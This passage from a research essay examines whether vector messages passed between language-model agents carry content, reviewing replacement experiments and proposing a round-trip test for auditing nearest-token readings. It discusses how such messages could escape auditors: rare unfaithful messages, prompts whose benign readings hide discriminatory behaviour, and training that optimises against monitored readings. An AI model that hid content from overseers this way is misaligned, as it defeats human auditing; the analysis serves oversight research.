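Several groups have tested vector messages without translating them. They keep the receiver and its question fixed, change only the message, and see what happens to the answer.

Zhang and Emu did this with LatentMAS, running the receiver on every question with the right message, with no message, and with four messages of similar length that the sender had produced for other questions. On the competition maths problems of MATH-500, Qwen3-4B kept 8.33 points of its 15.00-point gain when the messages were about other problems, so the other 6.67 points came from the content of the right message.

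The 8.33 points can't come from information about the particular problem. They may come from extra computation, or from something that messages about maths problems have in common. The test was a single run on 60 problems, so 6.67 points is four problems, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 12.50 points.

On GSM8K, messages changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only −1.00 point overall, because two effects nearly cancelled out. Messages about other problems reduced accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content added back 5.17. So a message can have useful content even when it doesn't improve the score.

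Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran larger tests, with 500 questions per condition and three to five runs. They also gave the sender facts that the receiver couldn't have known, such as which of four made-up names went with a made-up word. The receiver then had to pick the right name from four options. They tested LatentMAS and two other systems that send caches. KVComm passes on a selection of layers, and C2C uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for another. With Qwen3-8B as the receiver, the accuracies were:

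| System and task | Right message | Another example's message | Message set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, private facts | 100.0% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| KVComm, private facts | 31.6% | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| C2C, private facts | 23.0% | 22.7% | 6.0% |
| LatentMAS, medical exam questions | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% |

When the receiver needed the private facts, LatentMAS delivered them perfectly. When the receiver was given another example's message, about 64% of its answers matched the facts in that message, so it was using the content even when the content was wrong. KVComm transferred a little of the information. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts with C2C, even though accuracy fell sharply when they set the message to zero.

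On the medical questions, setting the message to zero lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a message about a different patient changed the score by no more than half a point. A drop after zeroing a message therefore doesn't justify the common inference that the receiver relied on the message's content. On ordinary benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues found that the right content raised the score of each of three Qwen3 models by at most 1.5 points. Their figure for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K has the same sign as Zhang and Emu's 5.17 points but is much smaller, and it comes from far more questions.

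Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, split the evidence for ordinary questions between agents and found that the content of the messages had a large effect. Their agents are diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over several passes. The questions came from QASC, a set of science questions that each have eight possible answers and require combining two facts. Each agent got one of the two facts and sent messages of four vectors with 128 numbers each. The receiver was right 80.8% of the time with the correct messages, 72.6% with no messages, and 46.8% with messages about a different question. If the messages had only given the receiver more computation or a general boost, the wrong ones should have helped too.

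In another task, one agent knew which of ten slots the question was about, and the other had a table of codes for the slots. When the researchers changed the relevant code in the table, the receiver gave the new code every time. This is more informative than a drop in accuracy because the researchers predicted which answer the change would produce. Gazzaev and colleagues point out that it is possible to find out that the vectors carry content that matters to the decision without translating them into sentences.

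### What replacement leaves unknown

The QASC result doesn't show whether the agents passed on the scientific fact or only a preferred answer. The second possibility is realistic because training encouraged the messages to preserve the label of the correct answer. Training also pulled the vectors that enter the receiver towards the embeddings of what seem to be short phrases about the answer. Unusually, this gives a reason to expect informative nearest tokens, so looking them up would be an easy way to find out whether the messages contain more than an answer.

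Swapping messages also can't reveal an effect that all the messages share. If every message from one sender made the receiver slightly more likely to recommend a certain product, swapping one for another would show no difference in that likelihood. Removing the message would show some effect, as it did for the medical questions, but not what caused it.

Changing a chosen fact gives the clearest results, but the investigator has to know in advance which fact to change and which answer to watch. This method works well for checking whether a message contains a particular fact, but poorly for discovering what else it contains. Auditors worried about unexpected content would like to read the message itself, so nearest-token readings remain attractive even though replacement tests are better evidence.

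### The round-trip test for a message

Replacement can also test a reading directly, through the round-trip test. For a CIPHER or HyLaT message, the investigator would replace each vector with its nearest token's embedding where the finished message enters the receiver. The receiver would then answer the same question four times: with the original vectors, with the replacements, with no message, and with a message from another example.

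If the message passes through an adapter, the vectors to replace are the adapter's outputs, because the receiver takes those in. For LatentMAS, an investigator could wait until the sender has finished, replace the input to each of its reasoning steps with the nearest token embedding, and run the sender's model over these embeddings to build a new cache.

How much of a message's effect the text appears to keep depends on the baseline. If the QASC messages scored 76.7% after a round trip, the text would have kept half of the gain over no message, since (76.7 − 72.6) / (80.8 − 72.6) = 0.5, but 88% of the effect of content measured against a wrong message. A report should give both numbers, since both would be correct.

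The test also needs a task on which the right message makes a large difference. On Zhang and Emu's 60 maths problems, the right content made a difference of only four correct answers, which is too small to measure reliably what fraction of it survived. Cheng and colleagues' private facts would suit the test much better, because the gap between the right message and a wrong one is almost 89 points.

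None of the message replacements in these three studies is a round trip, and no published audit appears to include one. In one of Cheng and colleagues' conditions, the receiver gets the private facts as text, but that text is the sender's original information, not a translation of the message. The written plans in Du and colleagues' experiment come closest to a round trip, because they are roughly what a readout of the vectors would produce. Tests of nearest or most probable tokens on a single model's own reasoning vectors are encouraging, but they changed only one position at a time, usually where the model was confident.

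If a message passed, the text would account for the receiver's behaviour on the questions tested, which would be useful to know even if the text looked odd. But a pass is informative only if the message affects the receiver's behaviour. On the medical questions, even a message about the wrong patient would have passed a test based on accuracy.

If a message failed after its vectors were replaced with their nearest tokens, the tokens would have left out something the receiver uses or added something misleading. The missing part might be the sender's uncertainty, or the replacement might have garbled a few word pieces. A misspelt name could be enough to change an answer that depends on it. Failure would therefore not show that the vectors concealed anything.

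### Rare messages and benign descriptions

Passing on average is weak evidence about unusual messages. If 0.3% of messages were unfaithful to their readings, a sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing without a failure, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. So if 1,000 messages all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about three in 1,000, or up to 3,000 unfaithful messages per million. This limit applies only if later messages resemble those in the test. Average accuracy is even less sensitive. It would change by at most a tenth of a percentage point if one message in 1,000 had a completely different effect from its text.

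Rare cases matter most when someone relies on the reading as a description. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a trained prompt could do something harmful while its nearest tokens spell a benign description, which its supplier could then show to customers. In their example of a prompt that ranks job applicants, the description might be true of almost every application and false only for members of a minority. A customer who checked the description against the prompt's behaviour on a typical sample would find that it matched. The same could happen with a company's readable log of agent messages. The text would match what the agents did on most days but be least reliable in the few cases that someone later wanted to investigate.

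For settings that need strict auditing, Liu recommends sending a short statement in ordinary text along with the vectors, and checking that the two belong together and agree in meaning. The statement comes from the sender rather than from a projection, so it can be read without a nearest-token lookup.

### How far the results for trained prompts apply

The geometric argument also applies to any message vector that enters a model as input, so the nearest tokens alone can't prove what a message does. The 2021 experiments provide much less evidence about how often the reading of a message will be wrong.

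In those experiments, training adjusted the numbers in each prompt for a single task. A sender uses the same weights to compute a new message for each input, and nobody adjusts the result. For its messages to read consistently as some unrelated text, those weights would have to produce such vectors even for inputs the sender had never seen. That may be possible, but finding one misleading prompt for each of five tasks doesn't show that it is.

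Some of these systems send four, six or eight vectors. In GPT-2 Large, four-token prompts matched their target texts much less well than longer ones did, so it may be harder to give a very short message an arbitrary reading. But this may not hold for current models, which are far larger, and an auditor learns little from a four-token reading even when it is accurate.

The biggest difference is what training rewards. Khashabi and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulled each prompt towards an unrelated text. CIPHER and LatentMAS don't train the messages. The losses for Interlat and HyLaT have no term for nearest tokens, and the loss for the diffusion agents seems to favour relevant ones. None of these systems trains its messages to read as fluent text about the wrong subject, so nearest-token readings are more likely to be incomplete or meaningless than deceptive.

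That could change if developers trained agents using the readings. Penalising messages whose nearest tokens look bad would reward agents for sending vectors with acceptable nearest tokens, whatever those vectors did to the receiver, so the readings would be harder to trust. Wang and colleagues note a related concern about models that reason in text, where monitoring can become less reliable once training optimises against it.
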